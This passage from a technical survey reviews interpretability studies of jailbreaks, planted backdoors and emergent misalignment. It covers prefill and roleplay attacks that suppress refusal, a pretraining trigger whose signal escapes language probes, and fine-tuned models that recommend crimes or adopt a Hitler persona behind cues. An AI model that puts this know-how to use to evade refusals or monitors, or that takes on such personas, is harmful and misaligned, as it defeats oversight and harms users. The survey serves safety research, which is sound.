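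The position of the change also mattered. In a separate run, adding the harm direction over the first half of the response restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it only over the second half restored refusal in 6%, even at double strength. The first half included the attacker's words and about seven of the model's own tokens. When Kwon added the direction over only the model's own tokens, refusal was at most 3%, so adding it over the attacker's words was essential. An earlier version of this comparison had included those words in the whole-response condition but not in the halves, which mixed up the position of the change with its size.

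Shifting activations toward those of normal refusals was more effective. Kwon averaged activations from early in normal refusals, subtracted the corresponding average for attacked responses, and added the difference during new attacks. This restored refusal in 74 of 100 requests that Kwon had not used to calculate the difference. Refusal of harmless requests under the same attack rose only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, which is from another model family, the method restored refusal in 69% of requests, compared with 2% for a random direction.

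This is good evidence that the state is enough to restore refusal in most cases, but the state may not represent a decision to refuse. It came from responses in which the model was already writing a refusal, so it may partly encode the refusal's wording. Another of Kwon's measurements shows that the words at a position can strongly affect the projection onto the harm direction. The attack lowered this projection at the start of the response from 2.80 to 0.22, but an unrelated harmless opening lowered it further, to −0.82.

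Blocking attention from early response tokens to the attacker's words raised refusal from 3% to 24%, so continued access to those words was only part of the cause. Blocking the same attention from later response tokens had almost no effect.

Kwon then repeated the block on the base version of the model, which had received no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% of responses, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Since the attack works the same way on a model without safety training, it relies mainly on the ordinary tendency of language models to continue the text they are given. Safety training seems to affect mostly what happens when the attack's influence weakens, because the chat model then shifted more probability toward refusal words than the base model did.

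Kwon worked alone, and most of the causal experiments used models with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals. The study is more useful as an example of how to test an explanation than as a guide to how the largest models behave.

### Roleplay weakens the signal before the response

Roleplay jailbreaks surround a harmful request with a character, a scenario and instructions for the answer. Some of that text comes before the request, so it can change the activations at the request's tokens, and the harm signal there may not survive. A prefill attack can't change those activations because its text comes after the request.

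Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and format. They calculated r, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and δ, the same difference with roleplay. They then measured how much of the original difference remained:

retention = (δ·r)/‖r‖², measured at the request

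transfer = (δ·r)/‖r‖², measured at the formatting tokens just before the response

Each position has its own δ and r. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along r as it was without roleplay. For example, suppose r = (3, 4) at both positions. If δ is (2.4, 3.2) at the request, retention is 20/25 = 0.8. If δ is (2, −1) just before the response, transfer is 2/25 = 0.08. The second δ is still almost half as long as r, so a low score can mean that the difference has changed direction as well as shrunk.

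In three models, requests that the model stopped refusing under roleplay had retention scores of 0.75 to 0.80 in late layers, but transfer scores of only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the roleplay, transfer scores were higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The signal of harm thus remained at the request but was much weaker where the response began. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference just before the response had shrunk to about a quarter of its original length. Together with Gemma's transfer score of 0.114, this implies that the difference had also turned roughly 60 degrees.

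For the Llama and Qwen models, the prompts without roleplay contained a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so some of the change might have come from removing that message. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the message can't explain Gemma's result.

To test causation, Chowdhury and colleagues first restored the missing difference just before the response. Some settings brought refusal back to 100%, but they had used the same requests to calculate the difference, choose the settings and test them, so they treat the result as exploratory.

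Their better evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B and 258 requests they had set aside for the final test, though earlier parts of the project had used some of this material. In roleplay prompts, they replaced the outputs of selected components with the outputs from the same prompt without its scenario. Replacing three attention heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6 to 62.6. They replaced other components to counter the effect of the answer instructions. Replacing an MLP in layer 10 reduced compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5. Replacing random groups of heads did not reproduce these effects.

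In the reverse experiment, copying the layer 15 outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it increased harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, and copying those of the layer 12 heads increased it by 1.2 points. These components therefore contributed much more to the jailbreak than they could produce on their own. The researchers also could not establish what the layer 15 heads responded to. They suspected that the heads distinguished acting out a scenario from analyzing it, but changing the wording of the analysis instruction also changed the result.

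Steering against the scenario's effect to restore refusal also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Llama, this steering reduced compliance with harmful requests by 54.5 points when the prompt had no persona, but by only 14.1 when it had one. A result from one roleplay prompt may therefore not apply to another, even if both contain the same scenario.

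### Refusal can also depend on written reasoning

When a reasoning model refuses a request, part of the cause may be in its written reasoning, which editing activations leaves in place. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. It complied with 39% when they kept its original reasoning, and with 94% when it could write new reasoning during steering. When they pasted in that new reasoning and stopped steering, it complied with 48%. The new reasoning could therefore produce part of the effect without steering, as the text did in Liu's experiment on switching to Chinese.

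Steering with the reasoning removed gave 70% compliance, up from 39%. Yang and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that the original reasoning was counteracting the steering. But none of their six conditions removed the reasoning without steering, so some of the increase could have come from the removal alone.

### A checklist for causal claims

A claim that a direction or component causes a switch should pass these tests:

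1. **Matched random directions.** Add many random directions of the same length at the same layers and tokens, and report every result as well as the average. If the proposed direction were no different from the others, the chance that it would beat all n of them is 1/(n + 1). It would take 19 random directions to reduce this to 5%, and 99 to reduce it to 1%.

2. **A benign patch.** When copying activations from a harmful request, repeat the procedure with activations from a harmless one. If both restore refusal, the patch may only have interrupted the attack.

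3. **Held-out prompts.** Use one set of prompts to extract the direction, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third to measure the effect. Close paraphrases should stay in the same set.

4. **Necessity and sufficiency.** Test removal and addition separately, and remember that other components may compensate for a missing one. Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model one at a time, and refusal never fell.

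5. **Side effects and scoring.** Apply the same change to harmless requests, and check that the responses are coherent. Have people read a sample, too. In a check by Yang and colleagues, a list of common refusal phrases recognized only 36% of the reasoning model's refusals.

6. **Another training run.** Repeat the test on a separately trained model if possible. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models of a billion parameters. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their rates of non-refusal on individual jailbreak prompts had a correlation of 0.984. With separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective type of jailbreak for one model was also the most effective for the other in only 27% of such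 pairs, so a mechanism found in one model may not explain the jailbreaks that work on another.

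## Tracing a circuit from trigger to output: backdoors

The refusal experiments identified directions and components that affect a switch, but they didn't trace the signal from the triggering words to the output. Tracing this path is easier with a known backdoor, because the researcher knows which tokens cause the switch and can alter them without changing the rest of the prompt. The most detailed work of this kind is on the Gaperon models and their switch from English to French.

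### Why the Gaperon models suit the task

Kulumba and colleagues study a backdoor that changes the language of a model's output, rather than a harmful backdoor, for two reasons. Training on harmful triggers can make a model behave worse even when the trigger is absent, whereas a change of language does no damage. Harmful output is also hard to score precisely, but a change of language can be measured on a continuous scale from the scores the model gives to French and English words.

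*Gaperon* mixed the triggered texts into pretraining, and the models saw each text only once. In the 8-billion-parameter model, trigger tokens made up about one in four million training tokens. *Gaperon* reports that the French trigger worked on 91.2% of 1,000 new documents in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter one and 99.3% in the largest. A second trigger, which switches the output to German, worked almost as often.

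### Measuring what one component contributes

Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, comparing the clean, corrupt and patched runs by the logit difference (LD) between French and English tokens, as in the first section. The median LD was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when they replaced the trigger's input vectors with random noise. Suppose that patching one component raises the LD from −0.9 to 3.1. Then

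recovery = (3.1 − (−0.9)) / (5.5 − (−0.9)) = 4.0 / 6.4 = 62.5%

The result depends on the method of corruption. When the researchers replaced the trigger with common English words instead, the median LD was −2.4, so full recovery required a rise of 7.9. A rise of 4.0 would then count as only 51%. (The paper argues that noise inflates recovery by making the gap between the clean and corrupt runs too wide. But its own medians show a narrower gap with noise, and a wider gap would lower the percentage.)

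The choice between noise and English words mattered mainly in the earliest layers. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Although noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags, in six of ten test cases, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31.

Ablation reverses the procedure by putting one corrupt activation into the clean run. The researchers call the result mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery. If the LD fell to −1.4, recovery would be −0.5/6.4, or about −8%, and mitigation would be 108%. A figure above 100% means the corrupt activation pushed the model further from French than corrupting the whole trigger did, so it probably reflects general disruption.

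As a control, Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens. The median LD was then −0.5, close to the −0.7 without a trigger. French scored higher than English for 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and 12% of those with the shuffled one.

### Early layers assemble the trigger

To find where the signal forms, the researchers restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve that rose mostly between layers 3 and 7. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was close to 100% from the first layer. The information was therefore in the trigger's tokens from the start, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered it at the last position.

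None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With scrambled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero. Someone who tested only individual heads could easily miss this step, even though the switch depends on it.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with fake Latin ones and also found that the signal forms early, in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's layers and within the first four to seven layers of the largest model.

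The order of the words matters much less than the order of the tokens within each word. If A, B and C are the three words, the success rates were:

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together in any order. But a pure sum can't explain why reversing the words has such a large effect. They propose that the reversed order puts words in positions that later heads aren't adapted to. However, each word's position in C B A also occurs in an order that works: C is first in C A B, B is in the middle in A B C, and A is last in B C A. The cause must therefore involve a combination of positions, and nobody has identified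 it.

### Middle layers carry a signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position, but no MLP seems to develop it further. Patching any one MLP in layers 5 to 30 lowered the LD by 5% to 20% of the full effect. This may be because an activation from the clean run doesn't fit with the corrupt activations around it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that these MLPs suppress French.

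To test whether the signal resembled ordinary French, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes detected natural French at every layer. For English text followed by the trigger, the predicted probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and near 1 only at the end. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, with about 95% mitigation when English words were used for the corruption.

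Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates natural French from English. They computed that direction by averaging the difference between French and English over the 30 sentence pairs, which gives a meaningful direction only if the differences roughly agree. Their own check weakens the conclusion, because the differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, have no stable language direction for the signal to be orthogonal to, so they treat the patching experiments as their main evidence.

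The probes have a related weakness. Sixty sentences in 4,096 dimensions can be separated along many directions, so another linear probe might find a signal that these missed. The experiment still shows that a monitor looking for ordinary signs of French in the middle layers could miss this backdoor.

The researchers also describe the circuit as a pipeline through a single position. Corrupting that position in late layers is a weak test of this claim, because it would disrupt almost any prediction. Layer 17 may read the trigger a second time. Patching that layer's attention restored 22% of the effect on average, though the amount varied widely between prompts. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens in only the last few layers had no effect, but the switch weakened as the researchers extended the block back toward layer 17.

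### The last MLP produces French

The MLP in the last layer restored about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. Its output directly raises the scores of French tokens. The probes also begin to classify the text as French at this point.

These percentages are not shares of a total, since the effects of the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30, at −5% to −20% each, would add up to −130% or lower. The last MLP's output restores 62% when everything else stays corrupt. But that output also depends on the signal from earlier layers, so the figure doesn't mean that the last MLP accounts for 62% of the switch.

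### Whether the trigger reuses existing language circuits

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the trigger's effect and compared them with the heads that normally control the output language. To find the trigger heads, they copied each head's average output with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the correct French continuation became. To find the natural language heads, they did the same with French and English contexts and no trigger. They then compared the top ten heads from each list using the Jaccard index:

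Jaccard index = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the two lists of ten heads shared between three (3/17) and six (6/14). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French lists shared five heads and the German lists six. Two lists drawn at random from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

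That comparison probably overstates how surprising the overlap is, because it treats every head as equally likely to appear on a list. Both procedures measure the probability of a word in the target language, so both favor heads that write strongly to the output, most of which are in late layers. Comparing these lists with the top heads for an unrelated change in output would help show whether this shared bias explains the overlap.

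The ablation evidence is also mixed. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned so much French that other components can take over from the removed heads, a plausible but untested explanation.

The two studies mostly describe different parts of the network, so their findings may be compatible. One finds that the trigger reuses the model's language circuits, and the other that its signal takes a separate route. The shared French heads with the clearest effects are in layers 27 and 30, whereas the probes miss the signal most consistently in layers 17 to 26. The model could detect the trigger and carry its signal forward separately, then use its ordinary French circuits near the end of the network. Kulumba and colleagues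 likewise conclude that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and natural French alike.

The difference in methods explains another apparent conflict. Lasnier's account of the main trigger heads omits the early heads that assemble the trigger, as expected if each contributes at most 3%. Layer 17 appears in both studies, since one of its heads was among the strongest for both the French and German triggers. Neither study followed both natural French and triggered text through every layer with the same patching method, which would most directly test where the two routes join.

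### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Corrupting the last position can stop the switch, but it can also make the output nonsensical. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for a smaller target to edit. They trained SAEs on a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer.

They first looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests help exclude features that merely represent French. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of triggers detected) and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

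They then tested up to ten of the best features in each SAE on 100 English prompts. For steering, they added one feature's direction to prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model continued in French. For ablation, they removed the selected features from triggered prompts. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, which alone can disable the trigger, so they counted an ablation only if the trigger still worked at least half the time with the SAE in place and no features removed.

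The table shows individual SAEs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on data with extra examples of the trigger:

| Source of features | Best F1 | French after steering, no trigger | French with trigger, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97%, 100% |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 98%, 98% |
| Residual stream, smaller SAE | 0.999 | 89% | 82%, 3% |
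| Residual stream, larger SAE | 0.998 | 4% | 89%, 28% |

All four contain a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features gave substantial control. After ablation with the smaller SAE, the model continued in English on 89% of triggered prompts. The larger SAE could suppress French but rarely induce it, so even a good detector in the residual stream may not be enough to cause the behavior.

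The circuit could explain the difference between sources. By layer 15, earlier heads have written the trigger's signal to the residual stream. One layer's attention or MLP can respond to that signal without adding much to it, so removing its response leaves the signal in place. This result doesn't rule out that attention features can control a backdoor, because in this model Antoun and colleagues tested them only at layers 15 and 26, well after the heads that assemble the trigger.

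In the smaller residual-stream SAE, the feature that best detected the French trigger also best detected the German one. This feature probably indicates that a trigger is present, not which language should follow. Such sharing was common but incomplete across the layers of this model.

Removing features from the same SAE reduced German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but steering with its features never produced German. Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without triggers, and steering with one feature from these made the model continue in German 93% of the time, so a single direction can be enough. The first SAE's failure may therefore have more to do with which features it learned than with the explanation they suggest, that the model saw too little German for a single direction to work.

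The trigger-free SAEs approximate the position of an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. They found features that control language, but when the researchers inserted the SAEs that gave the strongest steering, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. These SAEs apparently failed to preserve the trigger's signal, so they were little help in tracing it. (Searching for an unknown trigger requires other methods, which a later section covers.)

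At the last layer, the best French feature was active for 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts. Steering with it and the other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time, and the trigger still worked when they were removed. The feature seems to reflect a switch to French that has already happened inside the model. Yet a gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts, which shows why a high attribution score can't replace an intervention.

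### What may carry over to harmful backdoors

The closest evidence comes from backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models to give a wrong label, a fixed refusal or a harmful answer when a trigger was present. Classifiers recognized triggered inputs from the models' activations with 90% to 100% accuracy, so the trigger was again easy to detect. They also report that ablating about 3% of attention heads cut the attack's success by about 90%, and that adding or subtracting one vector could turn the behavior on or off.

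Those figures are weaker evidence of control than they appear. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiments with the fixed refusal. The original measure treated the backdoor as disabled whenever the exact refusal sentence was missing, so a reply beginning "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counted as a success. By this measure, ablating 32 heads (about 3%) in Llama-2 stopped roughly a third of the refusals, but about 99% of the answers were still refusals in some form. Subtracting the vector seemed 95% effective but restored only 46% of the good answers the model gave without the trigger.

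Even the original measure gave poor results for this backdoor. With 32 heads removed, the exact refusal still appeared 70% of the time in Llama-2 and 91% in Qwen. In their study of Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking whether English returns, though a language classifier doesn't measure the quality of the English.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used optimization to find small sets of neurons whose removal disables a fine-tuned backdoor. Removing 0.13% of neurons from a Llama model reduced the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 90.6% to 5.5%. Across three kinds of backdoor and two models, removing 0.08% to 0.42% of neurons lowered scores on general tests by at most 3.3 points. They conclude that a backdoor's circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities, which seems to contradict the overlap in Gaperon.

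Their numbers support the more limited conclusion that a small part of the circuit may be specific to the backdoor while the rest also serves normal behavior, much as in Gaperon. In Llama, the circuit that could produce the refusal backdoor by itself contained about 1.7% of neurons, but removing only 0.42% of neurons disabled the backdoor. At least three quarters of that circuit therefore remained in the cleaned model, and the overlap they report implies that nearly all of it did.

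Individual heads may matter more in fine-tuned backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reduced attack success by 38% to 60% by disrupting single heads in critical layers, whereas restoring any one early head in Gaperon recovered 3% of the effect. But attack success depends on whether the output crosses a threshold, so a modest change in logits could reduce it a lot. Disrupting a head in a working circuit is also a different test from restoring one in a corrupt run.

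Antoun and colleagues expect that other backdoors can also be divided into recognizing the trigger, carrying its signal and producing the behavior, even if the layers and components differ. This seems reasonable for a fixed trigger that redirects an ability the model already has. It is less clear for triggers that depend on the meaning of a situation, or for harmful behavior that unfolds over many steps, because the logit difference measures only the start of a response.

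Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing circuits in the same way. Current comparisons can't answer this because the harmful backdoors came from repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset, while the harmless one came from a single pass through pretraining. Planting the same language trigger in the same model, once during pretraining and once during fine-tuning, would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

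## Explaining switches that fine-tuning creates

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can create a switch that nobody planned, unlike a backdoor, whose trigger and behavior are chosen by whoever plants it. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, after which the model recommended crimes and praised dictators. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

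The size of the effect depends on the test questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts requested the same flawed code for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

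A model's behavior can change suddenly during training or during use. During training, its answers may turn bad within a few weight updates. During use, when the weights are fixed, a small difference in the prompt may move the same model from good answers to bad ones. Only the change during use is a regime switch, because training produces a different model.

### When misalignment appears during training

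Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how they completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned from insecure code in both of two repeated runs. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment was detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the two versions stayed near zero for the first eight of 40 training steps and then grew sharply.

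This is good evidence that misalignment appears late, but weaker evidence that it appears abruptly. The researchers looked for the last saved version without a statistically significant difference, and this method would also miss a small, steady rise until it became significant.

More sensitive measurements show earlier changes. Nadaf tracked the probability Qwen2.5-14B gave to prewritten misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code already pushed the model toward the misaligned answers, about 7% more strongly than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But a first step on ordinary chat data pushed in that direction at least as strongly, so most of this early movement isn't specific to bad data. The results are compatible with a gradual internal change that shows up in the model's answers only later, as in the belief model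 of in-context examples.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and compare their activations. They call this model diffing. Wang and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Run both models on prompts that bring out the new behavior, and convert their activations into features with an SAE.
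2. Rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. Steer the original model toward each of the top features, and steer the fine-tuned model away from it.
4. Keep the features that cause the behavior in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one, then interpret them from the texts where they are most active.

In GPT-4o, the ranking narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates, and steering narrowed those to ten. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model answer in a comically evil way. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

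The change in the toxic persona feature's activation was enough on its own to separate every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. The feature also became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models gave no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning, at least for this kind of misalignment.

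A difference in means can replace the SAE. Soligo and colleagues (2025) used one to extract a direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B, and could induce misalignment by steering along that direction or reduce misalignment by ablating it. They called the direction convergent because models trained on different bad data gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

That convergence does not hold for every pair of datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, compared with 0.77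 for medical and financial advice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between directions from different subject areas. A monitor built from one kind of bad data may therefore miss misalignment caused by another.

A large change in a feature is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest changes seemed unrelated to alignment. Many tracked the structure of the conversation or particular tokens.

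The researchers used the features' descriptions to choose about 30 candidates per model, and 20% of these induced misalignment when steered. Features picked at random from the same 200 almost never induced coherent misalignment, so choosing by description helped. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering worked. Steering the most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

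### Whether the persona already existed

Identifying a feature that can cause misalignment does not establish what fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning may have selected a persona the model already had, created a new direction, or damaged the model's ability to keep personas separate.

Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that fine-tuning selects an existing persona. Making a bad character from pretraining more active would be an easy way to fit bad training examples. But their method is biased toward this explanation. They trained their SAE before the harmful fine-tuning, so it could describe changes only in terms of features that already existed, even if fine-tuning had created a new direction.

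Nadaf tested the explanation more directly by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B, a small set of directions in its activation space, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the sets for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

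Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is the best evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The removal may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all, in which case it had no bad behavior to generalize. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce it. Nadaf also used a model that had already learned to be an assistant, so the experiment can't show that the subspace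 came from pretraining, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that persona vectors form very early makes that origin plausible.

Other attempts to block the persona during training have been less successful. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which constrains features linked to misalignment, worked for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returned with continued training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered Qwen2.5-32B away from a persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%. One possible reason is that training compensates when steering pushes the activations past zero along that direction, whereas Nadaf's removal sets them to zero.

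Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned when it adjusted only a small set of added weights, but 0.3% when it adjusted the whole model. After training on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment depends on the training data rather than on a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. Rewriting advice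 as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut misalignment by about half.

As further evidence, they told models to act evil and found almost no correlation with distance on average. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. Their results also don't show that fine-tuning built a new direction, because different datasets could activate different directions that the model already had. This would fit what Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, where each dataset activated its own combination of features and insecure code activated the most distinctive combination.

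Costa and Vicente (2026) make the case for damage to the personas in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A measure of how consistently models repeated their answers fell by an average of 75% in four models after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

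General confusion is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task. But "collapse" describes the questionnaire results poorly, because the average answers of different characters moved further apart. The term fits the activations in Qwen3-235B better. Across 1,000 personas, they varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, although this compares only one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift toward a bad character and lose detail in the others. So far, only the explanation that fine-tuning selects an existing persona has support from experiments that both add and remove the proposed cause.

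### Misalignment that remains behind a cue

Wang and colleagues removed nearly all emergent misalignment from GPT-4o with 35 small training steps on secure code. There are two reasons to be cautious about such repairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick repair was largely an artifact of response lengths in the training data. The usual test questions may also miss misalignment that remains.

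Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several supposed remedies with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data:

| Remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% safe recipes for other food | GPT-4o | Mention of a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
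| Train on 10,000 ordinary chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Present insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

None of these cues contains a harmful request. They work like a backdoor's trigger, except that nobody chose them, and the bad behavior they bring out extends beyond code or fish. A developer who tested the model with only the usual questions could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

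The remedies still helped, some much more than others. The 0.41% that remained after 10,000 ordinary chats is about ten answers in 2,400. When the code was presented as teaching material, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the cue present.

The researchers also studied inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, so the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that used that format. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time.

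Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, though the rate varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. This difference makes it hard to predict what will become a trigger.

The inoculation instruction triggered misaligned answers less often if the training data had resembled the model's own output. In an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, the instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

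These experiments mostly compare a cue with no cue, so they don't show whether the behavior jumps or rises steadily as the cue gets stronger. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that tiny changes can have large effects during use. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight questions, tried 200 such endings, and averaged 30 answers for each variant. On a 100-point scale of harmfulness, the variants of a question differed by an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. A convergent misalignment direction predicted these differences fairly well in one model, with a correlation of 0.69, but not at all in another (−0.06).

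### How tightly a behavior stays bound to its trigger

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to explain why some behaviors stay in the context where a model learned them while others spread. They propose that a default persona influences the model in every context, alongside local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads, while training under a more distant prompt mostly changes a local persona, so the behavior stays in that context.

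They measure the result by narrowness, in percentage points:

narrowness = rate of the behavior under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

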